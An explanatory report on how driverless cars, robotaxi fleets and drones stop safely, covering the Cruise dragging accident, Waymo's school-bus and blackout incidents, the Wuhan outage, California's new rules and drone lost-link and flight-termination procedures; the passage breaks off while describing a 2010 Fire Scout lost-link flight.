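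Manufacturers have a lot of influence over the draft. According to Sethi, an editor at SAE Media Group, the leaders of the US delegation come from Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and the robot industry's trade association. These people probably know best how the machines fail, but their employers or members will have to pay for whatever the standard requires.

US companies can meanwhile use R15.08, a national series of standards for industrial mobile robots and fleets of them. ANSI, the American standards body, lists a first part reaffirmed in 2026 and a new third part on the duties of companies that use the robots. The series can help an employer plan routes and responsibilities, but it doesn't fill the gap in balance requirements that Prather describes.

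ISO 25785-1 wouldn't have applied to the shows where robots hit children, even if it had been finished, because the draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. Robots in homes fall under ISO 13482, the personal-care standard, which ISO is also revising. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticised that revision for covering hazard identification and risk assessment without setting limits or proposing test methods. A manufacturer could then assess the risk of its humanoid falling on a child without having to meet a common limit on how hard it may land.

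## Stopping a single driverless car

A driverless car may stop somewhere dangerous. J3016, the SAE International document that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the intended end point of a stop a minimal risk condition. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, quotes its description of this as a "stable stopped" condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. A car standing in the fast lane of a motorway is also stable and stopped. Koopman points out that the risk needn't actually be minimal and that safety is explicitly outside J3016's scope.

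The car usually has to reach this condition without a driver's help. Waymo classes its system as Level 4. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Level 4 system should manage failures and stop safely by itself within a restricted area or set of conditions.

### Choosing where to stop

The manoeuvre begins when the car's software detects a fault, a collision or conditions it can't handle, such as thick fog. The software then chooses between stopping in the lane, pulling over and driving on to a safer place. Cruise (2024), at the time General Motors' driverless-taxi subsidiary, set out its rules for faults in documents it filed with a California regulator:

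| State | What has failed | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Something minor | Keeps working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Part of a safety system, but the car can still drive within tighter limits | Finishes the trip and returns to the depot |
| 3 | Enough to put its driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system | Switches to the backup and slows gradually, steering clear of places such as intersections |
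| 5 | The whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

In the last three states, the car then shifts into park, turns on its hazard lights and waits for a crew to collect it.

The worse the fault, the less the car attempts, because fewer of the parts it needs may still work. The table ranks only the car's condition, but the best place to stop also depends on the road and on what has just happened.

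On a motorway, stopping in the lane is usually the worst choice. A driver who approaches a stationary car at 30 m/s (67 mph), takes 2.5 seconds to respond and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 150 metres to stop. If a lorry blocks her view until she is 100 metres away, she hits the car at about 55 mph. A driverless car that can still steer should therefore pull onto the hard shoulder, or continue to the next exit if the fault allows.

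**At a level crossing**, the car has to clear the tracks even if that means driving with a fault. Suppose the warning lights come on 20 seconds before the train arrives, and the car needs to drive 10 metres to get off the tracks. Accelerating at 1 m/s², it takes about 4.5 seconds. If it first waits 15 seconds for a remote employee to answer, it gets clear about half a second before the train arrives. It's better for the car to wait before the crossing until there is room for it on the far side.

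**After a collision**, the car should normally stay where it is, because somebody may be underneath it. Koopman recommends that it not move until it is clear where every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone who could be under the car. He thinks a brief wait for remote help is justified even if the car blocks traffic. On a city street, a 30-second wait delays other drivers very little. The decision is harder on a motorway or a level crossing, where both moving and staying could kill someone, and no fixed rule handles every case well.

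### Who can intervene

| Person | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Ask the car to pull over, or call the company's support staff | May not notice the danger, and many trips have no passenger |
| Remote assistant | Answer the car's questions or suggest a route | The car has to wait for the answer, and the answer may be wrong |
| Remote driver | Steer and brake over a network | Delay, a limited view and a link that can fail |
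| Police officer or firefighter | Direct traffic around the car, speak to the company's staff through it, or use its controls if it has any | Arrives minutes later and may not know how the car will react |

Remote assistance is easily confused with remote driving because both involve an employee at a screen. The NTSB, following J3016, defines remote assistance as information or advice from a person elsewhere to a car in driverless operation. The car still steers and brakes itself, so if the link fails, it gets no advice but can still avoid a cyclist. A remote driver controls the car directly. If the network delay is 0.3 seconds and the driver takes 1 second to react, a car at 30 mph travels about 17 metres before it begins to brake. At 5 mph it travels about 3 metres, so remote driving is better suited to moving a stranded car slowly out of the way than to emergencies.

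A remote assistant can also do things the car can't. The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services before directing the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. The child had already walked to the pavement, so moving the car was much less risky than it would have been with someone on the ground.

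### Cars with no wheel or pedals

Police and firefighters have fewer options if the car has no controls. Tesla's Model Y taxis in Texas and Florida keep their steering wheels and pedals, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*, while its two-seat Cybercab has neither. Waymo's Jaguars have ordinary controls, and the purpose-built taxi from Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, has none.

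A steering wheel and brake pedal let the company's staff or a firefighter move a driverless car when its driving system is dead. Without them, somebody has to release the brakes and tow the car, or restore the system remotely. But the controls are little help if the only passenger is asleep in the back, and leaving them out prevents a panicking or drunk passenger from grabbing the wheel. A designer could still give passengers and rescuers a stop button, as long as it stopped the car in a way that suited the surroundings.

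On 4 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 1,000 Cybercabs, a day after Tesla put a limited number into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The car has brakes but no brake pedal, so the headline of ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles with no brakes* (2026) is misleading. The investigation is more about certification than any crash. US manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA wants to know how Tesla decided that certain federal standards didn't apply to this one. A manufacturer whose car doesn't meet the standards can seek an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla hadn't applied for one, and its engineering chief says the limit doesn't cover the Cybercab. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, told Reuters that he saw no reasonable reading of the standards under which the car complies.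 NHTSA's conclusion will determine how Tesla may sell and run the car, but it may not address how firefighters should move one.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then pulled over with her underneath it. This is the clearest known case of a driverless car's safety manoeuvre injuring someone.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with officials, hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the car, and then published both reports. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and the public version of its report leaves out many technical details. Koopman, who combined the two reports' timelines, advises readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light.

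At 9:29 pm, the empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. A woman was crossing on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Its speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's |
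| −4.7 | about 15 | She pauses, with oncoming traffic blocking her way |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.55 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | 18.6 | It hits her |
| 0.23 | Slowing | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | Rising, up to 7.7 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
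| 3.8 | Not given | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | Not given | A mismatch in wheel rotation puts the car in a degraded state |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived the accident with severe injuries.

Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had started braking at least 0.78 seconds before hitting her, which was when she landed in its lane. That left no time to recognise her, though braking slightly later would still have reduced the impact speed. Exponent also wrote that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. Braking hard from 17.6 mph, the car would have needed roughly 6 metres to stop, and it travelled more than 20 metres between the Nissan's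 impact and its own.

The software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way. Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either. It is much more critical of what the car did in the next few seconds, because an attentive driver would have felt the impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

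The car moved again because its software wrongly recorded a side impact. The software worked out where the car had been hit from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. By then the woman was so close that the bodywork hid most of her from the laser sensors, which could detect only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. After a frontal impact the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was, but after a side impact its rules required it to pull over and stop in the outermost lane.

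The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map labelled the edge of that lane wrongly, so the software moved the car to find a better place to stop. If the software had identified the impact correctly or the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault that contributed. Cruise's table of faults wouldn't have helped at first, because the car was in good working order when it began to pull over.

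The car stopped early only because dragging the woman made one wheel turn differently from the others, and the software treated this as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 30 metres. Exponent calls the response an immediate stop, but Koopman notes that Cruise's own definition of this state describes a gradual stop, and the car took 3 seconds to come to rest. Braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in half a second, even from 7.7 mph, its highest speed during the pull-over. If the spinning wheel at 3.8 seconds had triggered braking that hard, the car would have dragged her for about 2.5 seconds instead of 7. A wheel can also spin on ice or wet leaves, so a car that braked hard every time would often stop needlessly, but a needless stop within seconds of hitting somebody does almost no harm.

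Cruise's remote assistants, who were contractors in Arizona, connected within about 5 seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. According to interview notes, one of them said you could "see and hear the bumps". Quinn Emanuel couldn't interview the contractors to verify this.

A remote assistant who connected at 5 seconds and needed 2 seconds to react could have prevented very little of the dragging, even with a button that stopped the car at once. The car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Koopman suspects from the circumstances that the designers were trying to avoid more criticism for cars stranded in traffic. He also argues that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. This depends on the driver watching the road, as the Uber crash in Tempe showed.

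The assistants apparently never called the emergency services, although a bystander did two minutes after the crash. When the rescuers arrived, they used the car's connection to ask the assistants to keep the car still. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team still classed it as minor, and the team took about two hours to raise it to the most serious level.

Early news reports left out the Nissan, and Cruise's managers focused on correcting them. At 3:45 am an engineer posted on an internal channel that the car had moved with the woman under it. More than 100 employees knew this by the time of the morning meetings with officials. Cruise still kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", and showed them a video that ended at the impact.

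In most of its meetings with officials that day, Cruise played or tried to play the full video but didn't mention the dragging, because its staff had decided to rely on the video to show it. Connection problems may have kept some officials from ever seeing the end. San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies did see it and discussed the dragging with Cruise. NHTSA received a copy of the video within hours, but Cruise's first two written reports to the agency left out the dragging. The third, in November, included it. By then California had suspended the company's driverless permits.

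Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and said the evidence so far didn't establish that Cruise had meant to mislead them. That finding deserves limited weight because the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed none of the officials. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, adds that the firm's report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. In January 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating.

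The missing detail was the one other engineers most needed, because it gave every company whose cars pull over by themselves after a collision a reason to check what those cars do when someone is underneath. Without it, the accident looked like a hit-and-run in which a driverless car had braked as well as it could.

### The wrong answer about a school bus

Waiting for a remote assistant, as Koopman recommends, works only if the assistant gets the answer right. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop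 arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus illegally, but nobody was hurt.

The car had already stopped, correctly. In J3016's terms the assistant was only giving advice, but that advice set the car moving, so the distinction between advising and driving didn't prevent the mistake. The NTSB hasn't yet explained why the assistant made it. The assistant may have had a poor picture, or may have taken the human drivers going past as a sign that the bus wasn't loading.

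If the assistant wrongly says the signals are off, the car may hit a child, whereas wrongly saying they're on only delays the car by a minute. A safer design would let one person keep the car stopped but would not release it on one person's "No" alone. For example, the car could stay stopped as long as its own cameras detected flashing red lights, or until the bus drove away.

The January event was one of several. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. NTSB is also examining a pass on 14 January, and Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reports another on 25 March. The update evidently didn't end the illegal passes, and nobody outside Waymo can tell how much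 it helped without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote assistants.

### What the UN regulation asks

On 24 June 2026, a vehicle-standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security software vendor AUTOCRYPT, describes two parallel texts, a global technical regulation and a UN regulation. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, describes the UN regulation, numbered 185, as provisions for approving vehicles and lists categories from light four-wheelers to buses and lorries. The United States isn't a party to the agreement behind such approvals, so the UN regulation doesn't bind Waymo or Tesla there.

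The rules are based on a safety case, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer also needs a safety management system, which covers how the company finds and handles risks. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules also include a shared method for validating the vehicles.

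Fallback is what happens when the system can no longer drive normally. The rules also cover vehicles with no fallback user, the person who would otherwise take over. In these vehicles, the system has to manage the stop by itself, and the manufacturer has to show that it does so without unreasonable risk. The forum amended the fallback requirements in June, so summaries of the January draft may be out of date and designers should use the final text.

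A safety case can be more flexible than a fixed rule, because a manufacturer can justify both staying put after a collision and moving off a level crossing. But it covers only the situations somebody has taken seriously. Koopman records that Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through an accident like the one in San Francisco "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". An assessor reading a safety case for pulling over should therefore ask how the car establishes that nobody is underneath it, even if the manufacturer considers such an accident very unlikely.

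## Stopping a whole fleet of driverless cars

One company's driverless taxis share the same software, maps, network and remote staff. A fault in any of these can stop many cars at once or cause them all to make the same mistake. On 5 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The cars had the same software, whereas three human drivers might have reacted to the closure in different ways.

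The average stall rate per car does not show this risk. Suppose each of 1,000 cars stalls once in 10,000 hours because of its own faults. The company then has one stalled car about every 10 hours, which a single recovery crew can handle. Now suppose the cars never fail individually, but a server they all depend on fails once in 10,000 hours and stalls them all. Each car stalls as often as before, but all 1,000 need help at the same time.

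An ambulance can usually get round one stalled car, but when many cars stall, the way round may be blocked too. If a route is 20 blocks long and each block independently has a 1% chance of being impassable, the ambulance meets at least one impassable block on 18% of trips. At 5% per block, this rises to 64%.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopping abruptly with their hazard lights blinking. Some stopped before entering intersections, while others stopped in the middle and drivers had to swerve around them.

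Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car could request confirmation from a remote assistant before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that the assistants fell behind. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step when it had far fewer cars.

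The company then suspended service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service a day later.

Waymo's account leaves out how many cars stalled, how many requests they sent and how long the slowest answer took. The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often handle dead traffic lights, but without the missing figures nobody outside the company can work out how much of the gridlock its cars caused. Waymo attributes most of the gridlock to the size of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights.

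Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If a car can't move until the one in front does, responding to its request first won't get it moving. The assistants would have to look at the whole street and free the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark signals with less hesitation. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for police and firefighters. Sending fewer requests for human checks shortens the queue but leaves more of the cars' decisions unchecked, and the update deals only with power cuts. Waymo's cars disrupted San Francisco's traffic again during the Fourth of July fireworks, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, and once more in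 a November storm.

Koopman told Reuters, in a report carried by the Cyprus Mail, that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University who has advised the US road-safety regulator, wants federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Both think companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

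### How a shortage of remote staff stops cars

A rough calculation shows how quickly a queue can build up. Blasting News (2026), an Italian news site, reports that Waymo relies on about 70 remote assistants in the United States and the Philippines. It cites no document and doesn't say whether all 70 work at the same time, so the figure is only a rough guide. The calculation uses a fleet of 1,000 cars in one city, which is realistic because the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) puts Waymo's Los Angeles fleet above that. The other two inputs are assumptions: in an emergency, each car asks for help every 5 minutes, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds.

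The cars then send 200 requests a minute. The 70 assistants clear 140, so the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After 10 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 4.3 minutes (600/140).

This overstates the backlog if a waiting car sends no further requests. Suppose instead that each car sends one request for every 5 minutes it spends driving. The queue then stops growing when only 700 cars are moving, because they send 700 / 5 = 140 requests a minute. Of the other 300 cars, 70 are getting an answer and 230 are waiting, for about 1.6 minutes each. The table repeats this calculation with different inputs and the same 70 assistants.

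| Cars in service | Driving time between requests | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Wait for an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | about 950 | about 50 | Little or none |
| 1,000 | 5 minutes | 700 | 300 | 1.6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2 minutes | 280 | 720 | 4.6 minutes |
| 2,000 | 5 minutes | 700 | 1,300 | 8.8 minutes |

Doubling the fleet without hiring more assistants leaves the same 700 cars moving, and the additional cars all end up stopped in the road. If each of 1,000 cars requests help every 5 minutes, the company could park 230 of them and still have 700 moving, with hardly any queue if the requests arrive evenly. Withdrawing some cars early may therefore do more good than suspending the whole service once the streets are full. Raising the number of assistants from 70 to 91 would also let them keep up with all 1,000 cars.

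The total workload in the blackout was probably manageable. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, 70 assistants could have handled them in 50 minutes, although some would also have been busy with cars in other cities. This fits Waymo's explanation that the requests came in a spike. Network delay hardly matters by comparison. Blasting News reports that it averages 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad.

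Assistants could also give one answer to several cars. If five cars are waiting at the same dark signal, an assistant may need to check the intersection only once. But a wrong answer, like the one about the school bus in Austin, would release five cars instead of one.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic officer counted at least 100, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the city's fleet at more than 1,000, so perhaps a tenth of it stopped.

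Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles running into the back of stopped cars. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Local media reported that a few stayed inside for nearly two hours. One passenger told reporters that he had pressed the emergency call button repeatedly and the system ended the call each time. He rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to the Chinese portal Ifeng (2026).

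Police called the cause a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. EVMagz reported that Apollo Go's customer service blamed network abnormalities. According to a commentary published on Ifeng in July, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that stopped them where they were. That would explain why so many stopped together, but it isn't an official finding.

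If the commentary is right, the cars behaved as they were designed to when the link failed. This left dozens of them as obstacles in fast traffic on Wuhan's ring roads, and extra remote staff couldn't have helped because the cars couldn't reach them. Cars that could pull over without the network would have avoided much of the trouble. The commentary reports that a draft of a mandatory national standard, completed on 16 June, requires driving systems to handle on their own an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance.

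Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service on 1 April, and Ifeng reported it back in three districts on 3 August. The consequences went beyond Apollo Go. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reports that China stopped authorising robotaxis for several months and resumed in July.

### Police and firefighters who move stuck cars

When remote help fails, somebody has to go to the car. Blasting News counted at least six emergencies in the months before March 2026, some at crime scenes, in which police or firefighters had to move a Waymo themselves. In August 2025, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in Redwood City, California, couldn't get past traffic slowed by a fire, even with remote assistance. The highway patrol drove it to a car park about 30 minutes after the call. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* mentions an officer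 in Nashville who moved another Waymo out of traffic. Officers couldn't drive away a Zoox taxi or a Cybercab, because neither has a steering wheel.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing on 2 March 2026 that first responders were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance, which she considered unsustainable. Waymo replied that it had trained more than 30,000 responders worldwide and could now bring in extra staff during a crisis, but didn't say how many. The company has its own roadside team and local towing partners, but wouldn't disclose how often they go out. The training presumably makes each rescue quicker, but it doesn't address Carroll's complaint that public employees are doing the company's work.

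Six known cases are few for a service that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026), gave about 500,000 rides a week in May. But they include only emergencies that became public. California now requires companies to file quarterly reports of every immobilised car, which should eventually give a better count.

### Who can halt or redirect a fleet

| Lever | Who can use it | How fast it acts | Examples |
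|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension by the company | The operator | As soon as messages reach the cars, but clearing the streets takes longer | San Francisco, December 2025 and November 2026; Wuhan, April 2026 |
| Emergency geofencing order | An emergency official in California | The company has 2 minutes to pass it on to its cars | Available since July 2026 |
| Notice of noncompliance | A Californian police officer who sees a violation | The company must forward it within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent; it doesn't stop the car | Available since July 2026 |
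| Permit restriction or suspension | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | At once for an imminent hazard, otherwise usually after 30 days' notice | Cruise, 2023; Waymo, November 2026 |
| Software recall | The manufacturer, which files it with NHTSA | Weeks, in the June 2026 case | Waymo, December 2025, May 2026 and June 2026 |

The company that runs the fleet can act fastest because it already has a link to every car. But it loses money by suspending service, so it may wait too long. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended service in those cities in May 2026 after its cars drove onto flooded roads.

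Waymo prepared better for the storm of 18 November. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026), the company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service at around 11 am. One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and another broke down elsewhere in the city. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) suggests that the cars could not or would not drive through the water. Software that makes cars more cautious about floods can prevent the accidents seen in May, but it can also leave a whole fleet stopped at large puddles.

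### California's rules

The DMV adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, as it announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They put into effect Assembly Bill 1777, a state law of 2024. Since 1 July 2026, companies deploying Level 4 or 5 vehicles that weigh less than 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) have had to meet these requirements, which California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out:

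- Remote staff must answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds, at any hour when the cars are on public roads.
- An official standing near a car must be able to reach those staff through its voice link, also within 30 seconds.
- The staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- When an official sends an emergency geofencing message, which marks out an area to keep clear, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

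If a car has an override system, police and firefighters must be able to use it to immobilise or move the car, and the company has to train them.

The 30-second limits apply only to calls from officials, so a company could meet them and still have the same backlog of questions from its cars as in the blackout. It could keep a few assistants free for emergency calls, but the queue of cars would then grow faster.

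The two-minute limit for geofencing applies only to sending the direction. The cars then have to drive out. A car half a mile from the edge of the area needs another 90 seconds at 20 mph on an empty road, and far longer in gridlock. A car that has lost its connection won't receive the direction. Geofencing is therefore most useful early in an emergency, for keeping more cars from entering. Engadget's account of the November flooding attributes the pause to Waymo and mentions no geofencing order.

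The state's requirement for a voice device may face a legal challenge. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, points out that the federal government regulates vehicle design, so federal law might override the requirement.

California police now issue **notices of noncompliance** when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. In September 2025, police in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket, because state law allowed tickets only for an actual driver. Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025) reports that the original bill would have let police ticket driverless cars, but late amendments weakened it. The rule on notices sets no fine, and a Teamsters union official compared the idea to a "courtesy note". Arizona and Texas let officers cite the registered owner. Koopman told ABC7 News that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large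 company, and that what counts is what happens afterwards. Repeated notices about the same mistake could at least give the DMV grounds to act on the company's permit.

The DMV's strongest power is over that permit, without which a company can't carry the public. It normally gives 30 days' notice of a suspension, but can act at once if the cars pose an imminent hazard. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which must be held within 21 days of the request. The suspension stays in force in the meantime. The DMV can also immediately suspend cars covered by an open recall of their driving system. After its accident, Cruise lost its permits to deploy its cars and to test them without a driver, according to a paper from the California State Assembly.

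The new rules also let the DMV restrict a service without shutting it down. For example, it can respond to one dangerous behaviour by limiting the number of cars, their hours or the roads they use, or by requiring a safety driver on board.

### Five months from recall to freeway ban

Waymo's trouble with construction zones led to three of these measures in turn. In May 2026 the company took its cars off freeways. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles after 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that the cars would avoid highways until they had new software. They returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

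The construction-zone incident involving three Waymo cars followed on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, citing an imminent hazard to the public. Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets, which the order does not cover. Waymo says the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions.

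Five days is quick for a regulator, but the cars remained a danger to road workers in the meantime. The recall took even longer, and the update evidently didn't solve the problem. A recall establishes that the manufacturer has changed the software, but not that the change works.

The ban stays until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. A few months on the freeway without an incident would be weak evidence, since the cars had been back for about four months when the November incidents happened. The DMV could learn more by having Waymo test the new software, with a specialist behind the wheel, in many different lane closures, including layouts its engineers hadn't seen when they wrote the update.

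## Aircraft, trains and ships that cannot simply halt

A car can stop within seconds, though perhaps in a bad place, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air. A train may need several hundred metres to stop, and a large ship may need several kilometres, after which it drifts. These machines often have to go somewhere else to be safe, so much of their equipment has to keep working until they get there.

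### What a drone does when it loses its link

Before take-off, the operator of a larger drone normally loads a lost-link procedure, which starts when the watchdog timer runs out. A typical procedure has five steps, and the drone moves to the next step if the link stays down or it can't carry out the current one.

| Step | Fuel or battery | Navigation | Airspace and ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a few seconds for the link to return | Hardly any | Height and heading | Nothing is close ahead |
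| Loiter, by hovering or circling | Enough to circle and still get home | A reliable position | Other aircraft stay out of the circle |
| Return to a set point | Enough for the whole way back, including any headwind | A reliable position and a stored route that clears hills and masts | The route is empty, or the drone can detect other aircraft |
| Land | Enough for a controlled descent | Height above the ground | Nobody is standing on the landing site |
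| Flight termination | None for the motors, but the trigger needs its own supply | A rough idea of what is below | The ground below is emptier than the ground ahead |

The assumption that a drone has enough charge to fly home can easily fail in wind. A drone that flies at 15 m/s through the air, with a 5 m/s wind behind it, covers 6 km in 5 minutes but needs 10 minutes to fly back. If it loiters for 3 minutes before returning, it needs 13 minutes of charge when the link fails. In the same wind, a drone with 20 minutes of charge that turned round after 10 minutes would run out halfway home.

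A drone can lose navigation and its command link at the same time. Satellite positioning signals are very weak at the ground, so someone jamming the command link may block them too. The drone then can't loiter accurately or find its way back, and landing where it is may be the best remaining choice.

A drone that nobody can command should return by a predictable route. If air traffic controllers know the route in advance, they can move other aircraft out of the way.

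### Flight termination

Flight termination means deliberately ending a flight to keep the aircraft from reaching people or property. The command may cut the motors, open a parachute, or set a winged drone's controls so that it spirals down. A person can send the command, or the drone can terminate its own flight when it reaches a boundary.

The table compares two ways of bringing down a 10 kg drone flying at 15 m/s at a height of 120 metres. The figures are illustrative. They exclude air resistance for the falling drone and are based on a parachute that opens at once, sinks at 5 m/s and drifts with a 10 m/s wind.

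| | Motors cut | Parachute |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the ground | 5 s | 24 s |
| Horizontal distance | 74 m forwards | 240 m downwind |
| Speed on landing | 51 m/s | 11 m/s |
| Energy on landing | 13 kJ | 0.6 kJ |

The parachute cuts the impact energy about twentyfold, but the drone can come down much further away, possibly on a road it would otherwise have missed. The boundary that triggers termination therefore has to be at least as far inside the edge of the permitted area as the drone can travel under the parachute.

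On 4 July 2019, at Goodwood in southern England, a remote pilot lost control of the Alauda Airspeeder Mk II, a 95 kg demonstrator for a planned racing aircraft. The kill switch had no effect, so the team could only wait for the battery to run out. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, before falling into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses. Nobody was hurt. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported in 2021 that the aircraft met no recognisable engineering standard in its design, construction or testing, so the accident is weak evidence of how often properly engineered systems fail.

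### The Fire Scout over Maryland

The US Navy's MQ-8B Fire Scout is a pilotless helicopter. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* gives its maximum weight as 3,150 pounds, or about 1.4 tonnes. On 2 August 2010 one took off on a test flight from the naval air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. FlightGlobal's *AUVSI Fire Scout restrictions after lost link* reports that the ground operators lost contact about 75 minutes later.

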